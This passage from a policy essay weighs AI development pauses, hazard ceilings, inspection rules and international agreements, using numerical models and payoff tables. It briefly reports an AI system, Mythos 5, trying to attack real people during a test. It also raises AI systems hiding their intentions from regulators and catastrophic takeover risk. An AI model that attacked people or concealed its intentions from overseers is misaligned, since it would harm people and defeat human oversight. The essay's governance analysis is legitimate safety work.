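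The numbers again come mostly from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe in a month, and the deadline allows a year's delay. Four steps show when the two promises conflict:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's *h* is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve it 5.84 times.
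2. If a laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.94 months.
3. Getting below the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline adds 12, which makes 30. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

This is a bare minimum, because a laboratory that devotes all its resources to safety research never develops anything. Putting safety research first, a policy Gan calls *learn-then-replay*, works with a year of such research if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. It works because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario. After a year, capability research that would have taken half of the laboratory's computing power takes only an eighth, and the rest can continue with safety. Customers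 get nothing for 30 months, a loss of 13 percent of the value of five years' services. Whether any policy works when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed value is an open question.

Gan's figure of 8 percent risk under this policy assumes a productivity of 0.69, while the figure of 75 percent at full speed assumes 1. At a productivity of 1, the policy's risk is 2 percent. At 0.69, the risk at full speed would be higher than 75 percent, because laboratories would learn less about safety. The comparison therefore understates the policy's benefit, as long as productivity is at least 0.69.

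If productivity is lower, the promises become much weaker. Gan's formula gives the lowest ceiling that a regulator could conceivably guarantee within the 30 months:

| Productivity of safety research | Lowest possible ceiling (hazard per month) | Chance of catastrophe in a month at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 0.57 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 75% |
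| 0 | 2.82 | 94% |

In the pessimistic scenario, the productivity of safety research is close to zero. A government that cannot rule this scenario out cannot guarantee both a date for finishing development and a hazard ceiling below the final model's own hazard. A law that promises both should therefore specify which one gives way. A cautious government should want the deadline to give way, because development then stops in the pessimistic scenario and continues in easier ones. If the ceiling gave way instead, the law would allow a dangerous system to go ahead precisely because safety research had failed. But the deadline exists because of the foreign rival, so a government can safely drop it only if it has another way to restrain that rival.

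A monthly ceiling can also leave the total risk high. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. The policies Gan simulates do far better because their hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. The ceiling doesn't require this, but a limit on the total hazard over the whole period would.

### Rules that inspectors can check

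No instrument measures hazard, so a working rule needs something that inspectors can observe. The AI Futures Project proposes four options for the United States, roughly in the order in which it would introduce them (though it would use only one of the second and third):

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | Companies can stockpile training data for later |
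| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Gains most of its time at low capability levels, where time is worth less |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Inspectors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors must estimate the risk, and companies will put pressure on them |

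Under the second option, inspectors could hardly tell safety research from capability research, because much work is both. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish whatever they do with the safety share. A company that used it for capability research would pay for all of it, and its competitors would get the results too. But a company that has to publish its experiments may keep its best methods out of them, which makes the research less relevant. For this reason, the AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5 percent and allow some exceptions.

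The risk cap rewards anything that makes development safer, including slower designs that people can understand better. But it is very permissive. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would create a combined risk of about 42 percent. The AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It also warns that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it dislikes, which would be harder under a rule that gives every company the same shares.

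Gan shows that these options differ partly in what they leave uncertain. Fixed shares and fixed lags set the dates, so the risk depends on how well safety research goes. A ceiling fixes the hazard, so the dates depend on the research instead. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if half as productive, and 52 months if a quarter as productive.

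If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the rule about older models raises it by 16.8, because the world spends longer with dangerous models. This argument against slowing down is weakest in the hard world, where it seems to matter most. The calculation assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the final milestone, for example because the finished system helps to align its successors, but in the hard world the finished system is the danger.

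So far the US government has asked for much less than any of this. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they voluntarily accepted internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, while the White House considered making the framework binding. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The audits could be useful preparation, since all four options above depend on people who can see what companies do with their computers, but they won't slow anything down unless somebody has the power to act on them.

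Mandatory inspection can have the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as effective as the center's staff and tools allowed. The institute also doubts that terms like "critical safety incident" are clear enough to enforce, because four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still have not settled which incidents it covers.

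A government that takes the pessimistic scenario seriously should reverse that default, so that companies cannot deploy a model until the evaluators finish. This would press the government to pay for enough evaluators, because companies would complain about delays. The rule would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, since a system that helps build its own successor can be dangerous before anyone releases it.

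### Agreements between countries

A country that pauses alone may have more time before a rival overtakes it than its lead suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, so it slows down when the leader stops and needs 12 months to catch up. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal if American companies paused. In Gan's model, halving the flow of ideas would lengthen the catch-up time to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen it only to 13.3. If the model is right, a government that wants time to pause should care at least as much about preventing theft of ideas as about restricting chip exports.

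The wrong domestic rule can raise the risk of catastrophe if the rival country keeps racing. In the model, the global chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed. Imposing a risk ceiling on the leader alone raises it to 97 percent, and requiring the leader's researchers to use older models raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in development, which lets a less careful follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. Minimum shares of computing power lower the risk to 41 percent because they spread the delay more evenly and support more safety research. So the ceiling, which looked best under uncertainty, may be the worst of these rules for a country acting alone.

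Several groups have proposed agreements that would also bind the rival. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to build an international "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI) and then agree to halt frontier development worldwide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a system based on nuclear arms control, in which an International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. In Gan's summary of the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips, and companies could train models only in data centres the inspectors audit.

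The politics are unpromising. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents rejecting global governance as American policy. Later that year, all G20 members, including China, endorsed a non-binding framework that favours light regulation.

Even if the two countries agreed to pause, each would have a reason to cheat. Gan calculates how much monitoring would deter them. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1. If getting caught leads to an open race, a country gains nothing on average by cheating as long as the chance of getting caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

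That sounds easy, but the time available keeps shrinking. Computers improve during the pause, so a secret project that would have needed 12 months to catch the frozen leader needs only 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors then have to look more often, which is more expensive, and eventually the monitoring uses up everything the countries gain from the agreement. These are the last dates at which Gan's example can support a pause that should last 36 months:

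| Assumption | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Never holds |
| Two months' delay before the leader can restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the leader's level of safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never holds |

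Gan invented the values for winning and surviving, so the dates are illustrative. The mechanism seems sound, though, and it suggests that a treaty should limit the growth of computing power as well as its use. If computing power stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time in this model would stay at 12 months, although better algorithms could still shorten it. A five-year pause like Plan A's would need either a halt in that growth or much cheaper monitoring.

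Deterring cheating also takes less monitoring than stopping it. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for. Governments that fear an irrational or badly informed rival can't rely on deterrence alone.

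The threat behind the agreement is weak in the cases that worry pessimists. Gan assumes that a country that catches another cheating will restart its own programme. But under his scenario's risks, which include an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than race against it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If alignment is very hard, a country that threatens to race is threatening to kill everyone, itself included. Cutting off a cheating country's supply of chips would be a more believable punishment, which is a good reason to combine a limit on AI with control over the hardware.

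### Objections to pausing

Some critics think a pause wastes time, because researchers learn little from weak models and would be better off studying stronger ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo have some sympathy with this. They think the 2023 open letter that called for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more capable systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. (They wrote this in June 2026, a month before Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test.)

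Gan tests how much a government gains by delaying a 12-month pause until models are more useful for safety research. If research productivity stays constant and knowledge doesn't become obsolete, pausing at the very start is best and lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start is month 9, but waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent. Starting too late can be much worse. After about month 16 of the 18-month takeoff, even a short pause raises the risk, because existing models are already so dangerous. At least in Gan's model, waiting for more useful AI therefore seems to risk a lot for a small gain.

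Critics also worry that regulation protects the largest companies, because a company with billions in revenue can afford audits and safety cases more easily than a start-up can. A government can reduce this advantage by applying the expensive requirements only to models near the frontier. A cap on capability could make the industry more competitive, because it holds back the leader and lets other companies catch up.

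The most serious objection is that a temporary pause might become permanent. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months and ended in a complete phase-out. Other moratoriums have been brief, such as biologists' voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. An AI pause could easily become permanent, because a regulator that demands proof of safety may never get it for systems that might be hiding their intentions. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so each year more people would be able to break a ban. Enforcing it could eventually require surveillance on a scale that only a police state would accept.

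How much this matters depends on the value of a world without advanced AI. In the running example, a permanent worldwide halt scored 45 whatever the difficulty of alignment. Pacing has an expected value of 53.8 in the baseline, but only 36.2 when the hard world is 60 percent likely, so a government that follows maxmin expected utility would accept even a permanent halt. But enforcing the halt might lead to a global tyranny. If tyranny scores 20, like the authoritarian victory in the earlier example, the halt is worse than pacing when tyranny is more than about 35 percent likely. Anyone who shares Bostrom's view of what superintelligence could do for human lifespans would also score the halt far below 45.

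People who are unsure about slowing down can still support preparation. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate well if it has to. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to the employees' letter with measures they think governments would have little reason to regret. Both proposals rely on option value, which is sensible, but an option is useful only if the government can use it in time. A legislature that waits for clear evidence may get that evidence too late to pass a law. It would be safer to pass the law in advance and specify in it the conditions under which it takes effect.

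### A shared limit in the running example

Suppose a government proposes a limit that covers every frontier developer, both at home and in rival countries. If the limit holds, outcomes are slightly worse in the easy world and much better in the other two. If it collapses, the results are worse than if developers had paced themselves, because companies that obeyed it have lost ground to those that didn't, the work they held back comes out all at once, and governments trust one another less.

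| Option | Easy | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared limit that holds | 88 | 75 | 45 |
| Shared limit that collapses | 80 | 40 | 5 |
| One developer paces | 92 | 65 | 8 |

Let *q* be the chance that the limit holds, and assume that it is the same in all three worlds. For a government that follows maxmin expected utility, the lowest expected values are at a 60 percent chance of the hard world. They are 59.6 for a limit that holds, 27 for one that collapses and 36.2 for pacing. The limit is the better choice if

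59.6*q* + 27(1 − *q*) > 36.2,

which means if *q* is more than about 28 percent. Other rules set different thresholds:

| Rule | The shared limit beats pacing if its chance of holding exceeds |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 7.5% |
| Maxmin expected utility, 10–60% | 28% |
| Minimax regret | 37.5% |
| Expected value, 35% chance of the hard world | 47% |

Between 28 and 73 percent, maximality permits both options. The maximin figure assumes that the government averages the two outcomes in each world. If the government treats collapse as a separate possibility, the limit's worst payoff is 5 and pacing's is 8, so maximin rejects the limit however likely it is to hold. This seems perverse, since the same reasoning would rule out almost any agreement that could fail.

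Pessimism about alignment makes the limit easier to justify. If the top of the range is 90 percent instead of 60, the threshold under maxmin expected utility falls to 12 percent. But a government has to estimate *q* honestly. Officials who have spent years on a treaty may overestimate its chances, just as a developer that wants to stay in business may underestimate *s*.

A government can also make failure less harmful. If a collapsed limit scored 55 in the middling world and 8 in the hard one, the threshold under maxmin expected utility would fall from 28 to 16 percent. Domestic limits that stay in force when a treaty breaks down, a schedule for lifting restrictions gradually, and good security for the models companies have held back would all help. A government can start on all three before it knows whether any rival will sign.
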